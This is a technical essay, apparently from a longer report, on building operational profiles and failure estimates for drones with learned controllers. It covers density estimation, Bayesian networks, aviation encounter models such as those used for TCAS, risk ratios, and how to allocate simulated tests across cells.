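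Walley's remedy is to let *s* vary too. If *s* can be anything from 1 to 10, the range for 12 flights in 20 runs from 43 to 59 percent, about 15 points wide. If the log had agreed with the pilot, with 4 flights in 20, the range would be only about 7 points wide. The extra width is useful because it prompts the tester to check whether the pilot was wrong or the 20 flights were unusual.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, mentions partial pooling as another way to improve estimates for small groups. The estimate for a depot with 20 flights would use some data from the company's other depots, and would rely on it less as the depot's own log grows. This is sensible for battery condition or payload but riskier for wind, because conditions at a depot on a headland may be very different from those at the rest.

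### Smooth densities for continuous conditions

Counting treats winds of 8.1 and 11.9 metres per second as the same and winds of 11.9 and 12.1 as different. Kernel density estimation avoids these boundaries. It places a small bump over each logged value and averages the bumps into a smooth curve. For *n* logged values x_1 to x_n, the estimated density at *x* is

f̂(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σ_j K((*x* − x_j)/*h*).

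K is the shape of the bump, often a normal curve, and *h* is the bandwidth, which sets its width.

For example, if three flights have strongest gusts of 6, 7 and 11 metres per second and the bandwidth is 1, the three bumps have heights of 0.242, 0.399 and almost zero at 7, which average to a density of 0.21. The chance that a flight's strongest gust is between 6.5 and 7.5 is therefore about 21 percent. At 9, the density is still 0.04 even though no flight had a strongest gust near that speed, because the bumps at 7 and 11 both reach that far. If the tester reduces the bandwidth to 0.3, the density at 9 falls practically to zero.

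A small bandwidth produces a curve full of spikes, while a large one blurs real features together and can give some probability to negative wind speeds. Beyond the strongest gust in the log, the curve consists only of the tails of the last few bumps, so it depends more on the bandwidth than on how often such gusts occur.

Cross-validation is a common way to choose the bandwidth. The tester sets aside part of the log, fits a curve to the rest with each candidate bandwidth, and keeps the bandwidth that gives the highest probability to the flights set aside. Dong and colleagues used it on a test problem with points in a unit square and got a bandwidth of 0.2. They then divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and estimated each cell's weight as the density at its centre times its area. Because the bandwidth was fifty times the width of a cell, neighbouring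 weights are nearly equal, and the profile cannot show any feature as small as a cell.

Zhao and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on classifiers that preceded this work, measured the uncertainty of the curve with the bootstrap. The tester draws *n* flights at random from the log, putting each one back before the next draw, so some flights appear twice and others not at all. The tester fits a new curve to this sample, repeats the process B times and calculates the variance of the B curves at each point:

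σ̂²(*x*) = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (f̂_b(*x*) − f̄(*x*))²,

where f̄ is the average of the B curves. For drones it would be better to draw whole days than single flights, so that each sample keeps the run of similar weather within a day. The bootstrap can only reshuffle flights that are already in the log. If the company cancelled every flight in a gale, all B curves will agree closely that gales don't matter.

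### Too many variables

A density estimate relies on logged flights near the point of interest, and with many variables there are hardly any. Suppose 2,000 flights are spread evenly over the range of each variable, and the tester wants 20 of them, or 1 percent, in the neighbourhood of a point. With one variable, the neighbourhood covers 1 percent of the range. With four, it has to cover 32 percent of each variable's range, and with ten, 63 percent. A neighbourhood that large would include both light breezes and gales, so the average over it no longer estimates the density at the point.

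The bandwidth also becomes harder to choose as variables are added. With several variables, it is a matrix that sets how far each bump spreads in every direction, and with ten, that matrix has 55 separate entries. Dong and colleagues mention faster algorithms and rules of thumb, but these mostly save computing time and do not make up for missing flight data.

They addressed this by compressing the data before fitting the density. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reduce each input to a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. They used a variational autoencoder, which treats each short list as uncertain, on camera images from a simulated underwater vehicle. Each image had 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers, which the network reduced to 8. They then fitted a kernel density to these short lists.

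The rebuilt images kept the essential features of the objects and blurred the background. That was acceptable for a program meant to recognise pipes and barrels, but it might be dangerous for a drone. Autoencoders learn largely by reducing the error over the whole input, and a power cable one pixel wide that crosses a 256-by-256-pixel image takes up 0.4 percent of it. A network could therefore erase every cable and hardly raise its error. It could lose short gusts from wind records in the same way, since a two-second gust is only 20 of the 6,000 readings in a ten-minute record taken at ten readings per second.

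A tester can check whether a compressed wind profile has lost important conditions by flying the controller in simulation through the original wind records and then through the ones rebuilt from the profile. If the controller crashes only in the originals, then even if the rebuilt records look accurate, the profile has lost conditions that cause crashes.

Estimates can also count common conditions twice. Dong and colleagues picked images at random from their dataset and weighted each one by its estimated density. But they had assumed that the dataset already represented real use, which would make common scenes appear more often in the random picks even without weighting. If two equally large regions of the compressed space hold 90 and 10 percent of the images, weighting by density gives them 98.8 and 1.2 percent of the total weight. Either random picks or density weights would be enough to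 account for how often conditions occur, but using both exaggerates the common ones.

### Storing how conditions go together

Another way to cope with many variables is to record only the dependences that matter. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one condition to another that depends on it, together with a table of probabilities for each condition given the ones that point to it (its parents). The probability of a full set of conditions is the product of the entries:

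P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π_i P(x_i | parents of x_i).

For ten conditions with five bands each, a full probability table needs nearly ten million numbers. A Bayesian network in which each condition has at most two parents needs no more than 1,000, because each condition's table has at most 25 rows with four free numbers in each.

Suppose a quarter of flights are in winter, when 20 percent meet strong wind and 50 percent start with a cold battery. In the rest of the year, the figures are 5 and 2 percent. A network with arrows from season to wind and from season to battery gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 2.6 percent, for strong wind and a cold battery together. Multiplying the yearly averages, 8.75 percent for strong wind and 14 percent for a cold battery, gives 1.2 percent, less than half the probability of this dangerous combination.

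But this network has no arrow between wind and battery temperature, so it assumes they are unrelated within a season. If the coldest winter days are also the windiest, 2.6 percent is still too low, and the tester should add that arrow or divide winter into smaller parts.

Networks can also account for cancelled flights. The tester includes a "flight goes ahead" variable that depends on the forecast and the company's rules, then calculates the other probabilities given that the flight goes ahead. The result is the operational profile. If the rules change, the tester only has to replace the table for that variable. The encounter models in the next section use networks fitted to radar tracks.

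### Measured and declared profiles

Recent papers on uncertain profiles often spend more effort on the mathematics than on finding out how people use the system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights a language model's results by the share of each type of task and uses sets of priors for its failure probabilities. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another, so its inferred reliability changed a great deal with the assumed mix of the two. The mixes were illustrations, although OpenAI had already published data on how people use ChatGPT, which the paper cites as close in spirit to an operational profile.

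Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for estimating weights from a log, but then declare weights of 0.20 and 0.80 instead of estimating them. Their system looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, and they divided chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. The number of statements is part of the answer the system has to find, so nobody could sort incoming requests this way without already knowing it. They acknowledge this and suggest molecular size as a substitute.

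The 2022 reachability study of learned controllers used a vehicle more like a drone. In its experiments, a learned controller steered a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, into a docking cage in a water tank. The experimenters started the vehicle from random points, and the distribution of those points served as the operational profile.

| Work | What the profile describes | Where the weights come from |
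|---|---|---|
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Types of task for a language model | Illustrative mixes |
| Tunctürk and colleagues | Chemicals with one hazard statement or several | Declared: 0.20 and 0.80 |
| *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* | Starting points for underwater docking | Random starts in experiments |
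| Dong and colleagues | Camera images from an underwater vehicle | Density fitted to images from simulated missions |

None of these four profiles describes an aircraft or comes from a record of ordinary service. A declared profile is fine for demonstrating a method, but it cannot support a failure rate for a particular operator. A paper that uses one should state this limitation as clearly as Tunctürk and colleagues do.

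### Checking a fitted profile

The basic check on a profile is to test its predictions on flights that were not used to fit it. Suppose the profile gives moderate wind a weight of 0.15, but 210 of the next 1,000 flights have moderate wind instead of the expected 150. If the flights were independent, the standard deviation would be 11 and the profile would be clearly wrong. But if they cover only 50 days, with 20 flights a day in the same wind, the standard deviation is about 50 and the result is unremarkable. Because flights close together in time share conditions, testers should set aside whole weeks or months. If they set aside single flights, the fitted data will include other flights from the same afternoons, and the profile will seem to predict better than it does.

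Zhao proposes a more demanding check of whether the profile helps predict outcomes in later operation. A profile could match the wind perfectly and still miss a condition that causes most failures.

To check whether a profile holds across seasons and sites, the tester might fit it to summer flights and predict how often each condition occurs in winter, or fit it to four depots and predict a fifth. If the predictions are poor, season or site should become a condition in the profile. A year of logs covers only one winter, so even with thousands of flights, the tester can't tell whether that winter was typical.

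Testers should also repeat the calculation with half and double the bandwidth, and with each cell boundary moved a little, to see how much the final failure probability changes. In the first section's example, gusts made a flight a hundred times as likely to fail, so moving one percentage point of weight from calm air to gusts adds about one failure per 10,000 flights. Moving it between two equally safe cells would change nothing. Tunctürk and colleagues tried this kind of test on their declared profile by letting the first weight vary from 0.05 to 0.35. The width of the range for the system's failure probability grew from 0.026 to 0.038. Most of that width came from the limited evidence about the models themselves, so more testing would have helped them more than better usage data.

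A less reliable sign of quality is that the estimate has stopped changing. The underwater study compared its profile every 50 samples using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is Σ P log(P/Q) for two distributions P and Q and equals zero when they are identical. The divergence approached zero, which the paper presents as evidence that the sampling gives a reliable estimate of safety across the full range of starting points.

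That conclusion is too strong. If each profile includes all the samples so far, 50 new samples make up half of the total when there were 50 before, but only a tenth when there were 450. Successive profiles therefore become more alike even if the new samples come from a quite different source. If all the samples come from one source, the profile settles on that source's distribution, which here depended on how the experimenters chose starting points. Vehicles returning from real missions might approach the cage mostly from one side, or in a current.

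The delivery company would see the same thing in its logs. After 100,000 flights under the old rules, the weight for strong wind would have settled at zero, but under the new rules it is 6.3 percent. Zhao notes that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile. If the tester could compare the log with the new flights instead of with itself, the error would be obvious. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite, because strong wind occurs in the new service but has a probability of zero in the old log.

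## Air traffic encounter models as operational profiles

Aviation engineers have operational profiles fitted to records of ordinary traffic. These profiles, called encounter models, are statistical models of how aircraft move when they come close to one another. Engineers use them to test collision avoidance software such as the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Each encounter is one demand on the software, and the model sets the probability of each kind of encounter.

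### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires safety studies before a new collision avoidance system enters service. Flight tests cover only a few situations, so engineers also simulate millions of encounters. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the encounter models that many later studies use.

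The laboratory first searched data from about 130 radars for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to become involved. Between December 2007 and August 2008, it found 427,367 such encounters (about 1,600 a day) in which air traffic control was guiding at least one of the aircraft, compared with the 1,683 encounters used for a model from the 1980s.

The search left out formation flights, military and other special-use airspace, and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, so the model gives them a usage weight of zero, just as the delivery company's old log did for strong wind. Approaches to closely spaced parallel runways are a common source of unnecessary TCAS alarms, so a false-alarm rate calculated from the model alone will probably be too low.

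Next, the laboratory extracted airspeed, acceleration, climb rate, turn rate, altitude band and airspace class from the tracks. For aircraft under air traffic control, it also extracted the angle at which they approached each other and how far apart they passed. Airspace class was new to these models. It matters because aircraft near airports climb and descend more often than aircraft elsewhere.

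The laboratory then fitted two Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probability tables described in the previous section. The first gives the encounter's starting state, and the second gives the probability of each climb rate, turn rate and acceleration at the next time step, given the current values. Filling in the tables is mostly counting. For example, if aircraft in one altitude band and airspace class were descending at a certain rate in 1,000 observations, and in 900 of those were still descending at that rate one step later, the table entry for staying at that rate is 0.9.

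Software chose the arrows by scoring candidate networks on how well they fit the radar data, with a penalty for complexity. For aircraft outside air traffic control, a second network would need 16 parameters with no arrows and 7,651,840 with every possible arrow. The best-scoring version had 9,296.

To generate an encounter, a tester draws a starting state from the first network and uses the second to move the aircraft forward one step at a time. Earlier models allowed only one turn and one change of climb rate per encounter. The newer method allows several, which makes the test harder because tracking software lags behind an aircraft that keeps manoeuvring.

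The tester simulates each encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system. The simulator models the sensors, the pilot's reaction and the aircraft's response, then records whether there was a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. As with the profile over external conditions in the second section, the tester can reuse the same encounters for every version of the software.

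### The risk ratio

The usual summary of these simulations is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Both probabilities are per encounter. Suppose 200 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 30 do with it. The probabilities are 2 percent and 0.3 percent, so the risk ratio is 0.15.

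The 30 near collisions may include encounters that would have ended safely without the system. For example, the system might have failed to resolve 20 of the original 200 and caused 10 new near collisions by sending an aircraft the wrong way. The ratio would be the same if all 30 were unresolved cases from the original 200, but the 10 new ones point to a different fault. The tester can identify them because each encounter was simulated with and without the system.

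*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both have it and respond to its advice. The second figure depends on pilots following that advice, but in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. A tester therefore has to assign probabilities to pilots' responses as well as to other conditions.

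### From encounters to flight hours

A risk ratio of 0.15 gives no indication of how often a drone will have a near collision, because it leaves out how often the drone meets other aircraft. Suppose a tester counts an encounter whenever another aircraft enters a zone 3 kilometres wide and 300 metres high around the drone. At a relative speed of 222 kilometres an hour (120 knots), this zone sweeps through about 200 cubic kilometres of air in an hour. If there is one other aircraft per 20,000 cubic kilometres, and the aircraft fly independently, the drone has 0.01 encounters per flight hour. With the system, its risk is

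0.01 encounters per hour × 0.003 near collisions per encounter = 0.00003 near collisions per hour.

Without the system, the figure is 0.0002. In a valley with a hundredth of the traffic, both figures are a hundred times lower, but the risk ratio is still 0.15.

The encounter rate and the probability per encounter must use the same definition of an encounter. In level flight, the near-collision zone's cross-section is about 305 metres wide and 61 metres high. This is 2 percent of the larger zone's cross-section, which gives the 2 percent in the example. If the tester doubles the width of the larger zone, encounters become twice as frequent but only 1 percent of them lead to near collisions without the system, so the risk per hour stays the same. Multiplying the new encounter rate by the old probability would double the calculated risk.

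Near collisions are also much more common than collisions. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten becomes a collision. That estimate and the 500-foot distance apply to crewed aircraft. Researchers have proposed smaller zones for small drones, since two parcel drones that pass 100 metres apart are in little danger.

### Independent and coordinated aircraft

An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may tell one of them to turn or descend. Their paths then depend on each other, so sampling the paths separately would give the wrong mix of encounters. Lincoln Laboratory calls the model for these cases "correlated" and fits it to real encounters between pairs of aircraft.

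Its "uncorrelated" model is for aircraft whose pilots receive no such help. The tester draws two paths independently and places them so that they pass close together. Single tracks are enough to fit this model. Kochenderfer and colleagues identified them by transponder code, since US aircraft flying visually without air traffic services normally transmit 1200. These tracks also represent much of the traffic that carries no transponder, but not balloons, gliders or ultralights.

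The first version used 74,000 flight hours of these tracks, all from one week in December 2007 and one in June 2008. Although the sample is large, it covers only two weeks of weather, so it has the same weakness as the delivery log, where flights on the same day shared the same wind. A 2013 update used about 295,000 hours.

In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (2020), Weinert, Edwards and colleagues assumed independence for small drones because air traffic controllers do not normally direct them. They warned that future drone traffic services could coordinate flights much as controllers do. Independence is also doubtful for two parcel drones from the same company, because their routes converge on one base and their dispatcher controls when they depart.

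### Drone encounters without drone flights

Modellers could fit these networks because they had years of radar data on crewed aircraft. Few drones routinely flew beyond their pilots' sight, and Weinert and colleagues could find no public collection of tracks from such flights. They generated paths from maps instead, reasonably assuming that a drone inspecting a railway would follow it. In sixteen US states and territories, they produced about 12.4 million waypoints along power lines, 4.8 million along railways and 0.9 million along oil pipelines.

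Weinert and colleagues acknowledge that these paths show where drones may fly but not how often. A tester can easily introduce frequencies by accident. If a tester drew waypoints at random from the whole collection, 68 percent would lie along power lines, because the maps contain more of them. Only 5 percent would lie along pipelines, even in a region where pipeline companies did most of the flying.

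Fast aircraft meet more traffic per hour, so modellers weight encounters between crewed aircraft by relative speed. Nobody had observed enough encounters between drones and crewed aircraft to weight those the same way. Weinert and colleagues suggest either weighting all encounters equally, which they consider conservative, or estimating relative speeds from the simulated pairs.

In *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data*, Weinert (2020) studied potential encounters between two drones. He used public maps of seven kinds of feature that a drone might inspect or fly near: power lines, railways, pipelines, major roads, golf courses, wind turbines and other tall obstacles. He placed points every 500 feet along the lines and boundaries, then calculated the distance from each point on one kind of feature to the nearest point on another. Across 21 pairs of feature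 types in 16 states and territories, he considered about 2.71 trillion pairs of points.

Many features were close together. In California, the median distance from a railway to the nearest major road was 0.61 nautical miles (1.1 kilometres), while the average distance from a railway to a wind turbine was 50 kilometres. The closest distances, averaged over all pairs of points, ranged from 3.1 kilometres in Rhode Island to 19.8 kilometres in Nevada. Weinert repeated the California calculation with points every 100 feet, and no average changed by more than about 4 percent. He also calculated the directions between points but found no reason to favour any angle of approach.

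Weinert acknowledges that some of the short distances come from how the maps divide up features. One dataset lists power lines and another lists their towers, so a single inspection job can look like two drones meeting.

Weinert concludes that simulations need power lines more than wind turbines, because drones are less likely to meet near a turbine. The distances between features only weakly support this. All 21 pairs join two different kinds of feature, so they exclude two drones inspecting turbines in the same wind farm, which may be the most likely encounter there. Two places can also be close together without drones ever visiting them at the same time. Weinert did not include the frequency of encounters in his study, so the results are closer to an operational design domain than to an operational profile.

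### Crewed aircraft below 500 feet

Small drones often fly below 500 feet, where the original radar-based model for uncontrolled traffic has no data. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) compares that model with six newer ones that start at 50 feet, two each for helicopters, single-engine aeroplanes and multi-engine aeroplanes. One model in each pair covers aircraft transmitting code 1200, and the other covers the rest. Underhill and Weinert generated a million three-minute paths from each of the seven models and measured how often two models put aircraft in the same bins.

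Helicopters moved much like the aircraft in the radar model, with an overlap along their flight paths of 88 percent for acceleration, 93 percent for climb rate and 95 percent for turn rate. But the combination of altitude and airspace class overlapped by only 50 percent, because the helicopters flew lower. In terms of the operational profile, behaviour within a cell was similar, but the usage weights were very different. Single-engine aeroplanes matched the radar model closely, and multi-engine aeroplanes differed from it the most.

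Underhill and Weinert therefore advise testers to use all six newer models for low-altitude work. For aircraft without transponders, they recommend only the three models fitted to code 1200. They also say a system should meet the required performance in each model separately, because it is hard to justify weighting one model more than another without data on traffic density.

This is a sensible way to handle unknown weights. Let w_i be the share of encounters that come from model i, a_i the near-collision probability with the system and b_i the probability without it. The overall risk ratio is

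Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i b_i.

If each a_i is at most 0.15 b_i, the overall ratio is at most 0.15 whatever the weights. The rule does not similarly limit the number of near collisions per flight hour, because Σ w_i a_i still changes with the mix of traffic. The models also leave out how many aircraft there are, and Lincoln Laboratory released a separate traffic-density database in 2020 to provide that information.

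Another weakness is that the models treat every height within an altitude band as equally likely, and the lowest band runs from 50 to 500 feet. A parcel drone at 200 feet would therefore meet simulated helicopters as often as one at 450 feet, though real helicopters at 200 feet are probably mostly taking off or landing.

### What newer traffic data changed

The models that reach down to 50 feet became possible when aircraft began broadcasting their positions, usually from satellite navigation. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) describes using broadcasts collected by the OpenSky Network, a community that runs ground receivers. The broadcasts identify each aircraft, so modellers could look up whether it was a helicopter or an aeroplane, which the older radar data did not show. However, receivers pick up only aircraft that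 transmit, and their low-altitude coverage varies by location.

A recent Eurocontrol model, CAFÉ, uses radar data from over 12 million flight hours between 2015 and 2018 and can represent wind to a limited extent. Weinert, Underhill and colleagues extended the US approach to encounters near airports with aircraft that are taking off or landing in a straight line.

Drones have benefited less. In *A Drone Encounter Model for Detect and Avoid Evaluation in U-space*, Pastor, Del Hierro and Barrado (2024) modelled encounters between drones, but they lacked operational data and filled the model's probability tables using expert judgement. The model builds each path from flight-plan segments such as straight lines, turns and hovers. Models for crewed aircraft usually ignore the flight plan because an encounter lasts only a minute or two, but Pastor and colleagues argue that a drone's autopilot follows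 its plan closely enough for the plan to matter.

The model builds each encounter outwards from the moment of closest approach. It draws the miss distance from a table that experts filled in, so the probability of a near-collision without a collision avoidance system depends directly on their entries. The model is therefore reasonable for comparing two systems but poor for estimating an absolute failure rate.

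| Model | Traffic | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, correlated | Aircraft under air traffic control | 427,367 encounters on radar |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, uncorrelated | Aircraft flying visually without it | 74,000 flight hours on radar |
| Newer models compared by Underhill and Weinert | Helicopters and aeroplanes, down to 50 feet | Position broadcasts |
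| Weinert and colleagues | Small drones on inspection flights | Paths from maps, without frequencies |
| Pastor and colleagues | Drones meeting drones | Expert judgement |

*em overview*, a guide to Lincoln Laboratory's public models, lists operational data among the requirements for an encounter model. The last two rows do not meet this requirement. A model that meets it may still apply only narrowly. For example, Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* describes a model for helicopter air ambulances, fitted to 758 flight hours from a single Massachusetts operator, and restricts its use to that kind of flight.

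### Standards and learned collision avoidance

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish performance standards for collision avoidance systems. According to Katz and colleagues, designers bring safety and alert figures from simulations to the committees as they work, and other groups often run their own evaluations. Aviation authorities then use the published standards as the basis for approval. For smaller drones, ASTM International has a specification, F3442, and Underhill and Weinert wrote their advice on choosing models with it in mind.

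*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes encounter sets that engineers generally accept as standard tests. One set is designed for a hovering aircraft that meets another aircraft in transit, loitering, landing or taking off. Results from such a set need to be weighted by how often each encounter occurs in operation before they can contribute to a failure rate.

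Designers also use encounter simulations to improve their systems. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, went through 15 months of alternating simulation and adjustment. If designers keep adjusting a system until it does well on one set of encounters, its risk ratio on that set will make it look safer than it is. Drawing new encounters from the same model removes only part of this bias, because the system may still be tuned to the model's errors. Flights can expose some of those errors. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version, partly to check the simulator, and a nine-month trial in ordinary service led to further changes in its alerts and tracking.

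ACAS X stores its decisions in a large table that gives a score for each manoeuvre in each situation. Some researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce this table using less memory, and others have trained collision avoidance networks by reinforcement learning. Katz and colleagues say that newer methods of this kind are often brittle. They report how much TCAS reduces risk but give no such figures for the neural-network versions.

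Some researchers have used mathematical proof to check the compressed networks. They can prove, for example, that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other is below. Such a proof covers every situation in the region it describes, but it does not show how often aircraft enter that region. A tester could find out how much the compression matters by running the table and the network through the same encounters and looking at those in which only the network has a near collision.

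### What a whole flight controller also meets

Encounter simulations usually treat the aircraft as a single moving point that carries out commands within set limits. Tests of a drone with a learned flight controller are partly meant to find out whether it does carry them out. Suppose collision avoidance software correctly tells a drone to climb, and the drone has 20 seconds to get away from an aircraft at its own height. At 2.5 metres per second it gains 50 metres, well over the 30 metres (100 feet) needed to avoid a near collision. If a heavy parcel and a downdraught cut its climb to 1 metre per second, it gains only 20 metres, which is too little even though the software's advice was right.

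Wind is mostly missing from the US models. Weinert and colleagues treat a small drone's airspeed and ground speed as equal, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second into a 10-metre-per-second headwind moves over the ground at only 5 metres per second, so it takes three times as long to cross another aircraft's path as it would in still air. The models also omit gusts that tip the drone, because they represent it as a point.

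Sensor faults need their own probabilities. The encounter models are largely independent of sensor type, so the tester has to add sensor errors in the simulator. Some studies leave them out. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which searches for likely failures of collision avoidance systems, simulates radar without noise. Sensor faults may also depend on location, since a drone can lose its satellite signal between tall buildings, where it also has the least room to manoeuvre.

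Terrain and buildings limit the available escape routes, and a drone that descends to avoid a helicopter may hit a power line. Weinert and colleagues advise against including such obstacles in very large simulations because of the computation they require. But a parcel drone spends much of its flight near the ground, so it would be better to run fewer simulations and include the obstacles when the profile covers the whole flight.

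The two-network method could also be useful beyond collision avoidance. A tester could fit one network to the payload, battery condition and wind at take-off, and a second to how the wind changes from one moment to the next, then draw whole flights from the pair. If the second network makes each wind value depend only on the one before, the simulated gusts can have realistic strengths but unrealistic durations. A controller that copes with half a second of strong wind may not cope with five seconds of it.

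## Combining usage weights and test results into a failure estimate

With a usage weight and test results for every cell, a tester can calculate a single failure probability for the whole service. Every flight falls in exactly one cell, so the law of total probability gives

P(failure) = Σ P(flight falls in cell i) × P(failure, given cell i),

or θ = Σ p_i θ_i. Here θ_i is the cell failure probability and θ is the failure probability per demand. Zhao and colleagues write the same sum for road vehicles, with driving scenarios in place of flights. The inland and coastal operators' failure rates in the first section came from this sum with two cells.

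The tests within a cell also have to resemble the in-service flights in that cell, as the earlier example of a wide wind cell showed. According to Zhao and colleagues, testers usually pick scenarios within a cell differently, often with an algorithm that looks for difficult ones. They then have to correct each θ_i for that choice before adding it to the sum.

### A worked example with four cells

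Suppose a company divides its flights into four cells by gusts and satellite signal and simulates 10,000 flights in each. All the numbers are invented.

| Cell | Usage weight | Failures in 10,000 tests | Cell failure probability | Contribution to θ, per 10,000 flights | Share of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | 0.940 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.94 | 21% |
| Gusts | 0.050 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 23% |
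| Poor satellite signal | 0.009 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Gusts and poor signal | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 46% |
| All | 1.000 | 2,071 in 40,000 | | 4.39 | 100% |

The weighted estimate is 4.39 failures per 10,000 flights. The unweighted rate is 5.2 percent (2,071 failures in 40,000 tests), about 118 times higher. At 1,000 flights a day, the weighted estimate implies a failure every two or three days, while the unweighted rate implies 52 a day. Only one flight a day would encounter both gusts and a poor signal, but that combination accounts for 46 percent of the risk.

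Two conditions that are fairly harmless separately could together give a cell a failure probability of 0.2. A drone case study in *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, suggests how. It allows satellite positions to be wrong by up to 1.5 metres under poor reception, and it rates position estimates from the camera and motion sensors only for winds up to 6 metres per second. In stronger wind with poor reception, such a drone might have no good estimate of its position.

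Multiplying the overall shares of gusts (5.1 percent) and poor signal (1 percent) would understate how often they coincide, as it did for strong wind and cold batteries. Their combined weight would be 0.00051 instead of 0.001, and θ would drop to 3.4 per 10,000.

### Too few tests and wrong weights

If the weights are known exactly, the remaining error in θ comes from the limited number of tests. With n_i independent tests in cell i, the observed fraction of failures has variance θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i. Multiplying that fraction by p_i multiplies its variance by p_i², and the variances of separate sets of tests add up, so

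V[θ̂] = Σ p_i² θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i.

For the four cells, this gives a standard error of 0.97 per 10,000 flights. Ordinary flight accounts for 94 percent of the variance and the combined cell for only 0.2 percent, because the formula squares the weights. The estimate for ordinary flight also depends on a single failure. If there had by chance been no failures there, θ would have been 3.45 per 10,000, and with three it would have been 6.27.

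The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 2.5 to 6.3 per 10,000. The normal approximation behind it is poor when most of the variance comes from a cell with one failure. The lower end makes little sense, since the other three cells alone contribute 3.45.

Errors in the weights affect different cells. If the true weight of the combined cell is 0.003 instead of 0.001, and the extra 0.002 comes out of ordinary flight, θ nearly doubles, from 4.39 to 8.39 per 10,000, with the same test results. More simulated flights would not reveal this error. A log of 2,000 flights would contain an average of two flights in the combined cell if its weight were 0.001 and six if it were 0.003, but even at 0.003, about one log in sixteen would contain two or fewer.

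Moving a weight δ from cell j to cell i changes θ by δ(θ_i − θ_j). Moving a thousandth of all flights from ordinary flight into gusts adds 0.02 failures per 10,000, while moving them into the cell with both gusts and poor signal adds 2. The company should therefore spend most of its effort finding out how often the two coincide.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) makes this kind of sensitivity analysis a regular step. Testers look for the groups of inputs where a change in usage would raise the risk most, then assign extra tests to those groups. However, the paper's models use only how usage and tests are distributed over the groups, and leave out the failures. With 10,000 tests in every cell, such a model would presumably give testers no reason to single out the combined cell, even though its failure probability is 2,000 times that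 of ordinary flight.

### Where to spend the test flights

For a fixed total number of tests, the sampling variance is smallest when

n_i is proportional to p_i √(θ_i(1 − θ_i)).

One more test in cell i reduces the variance by about p_i² θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i². If this reduction is larger in one cell than in another, moving a test from the second cell to the first lowers the variance, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal in all cells. With 10,000 tests in each cell, an extra test of ordinary flight reduces the variance about 550 times as much as one in the combined cell.

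| Allocation of 40,000 tests | Ordinary | Gusts | Poor signal | Both | Standard error per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.97 |
| In proportion to use | 37,600 | 2,000 | 360 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Smallest variance | 29,700 | 7,050 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 0.63 |

The best allocation puts about 74 percent of the tests in ordinary flight, 18 percent in gusts, 5 percent in poor signal and 3 percent in the combined cell. An equal split would need about 94,000 tests to be as precise. Testing in proportion to use is no better than an equal split here, because it leaves the combined cell with only 40 tests.

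The formula requires the values of θ_i, which the tests are meant to find. A tester can estimate them from a small first round and then allocate the remaining tests. But if the first round produces no failures in ordinary flight, the formula assigns that cell no further tests, even though it contains 94 percent of flights. Using a small positive guess for that cell's θ_i avoids this.

A wrong weight mainly harms the estimate of θ and does little harm to the allocation. If the combined cell's true weight is 0.003 and the tester uses the allocation in the last row, the standard error is 0.71 per 10,000, compared with 0.67 for the best allocation under the true weights.

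Tests meant to find faults need a different allocation. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) covers how to choose which parts of a program to test so that the delivered software is as reliable as possible. In its numerical example, a wrong weight for one part makes the software much less reliable than it could have been. The paper recommends a testing policy that does reasonably well across all plausible weights.

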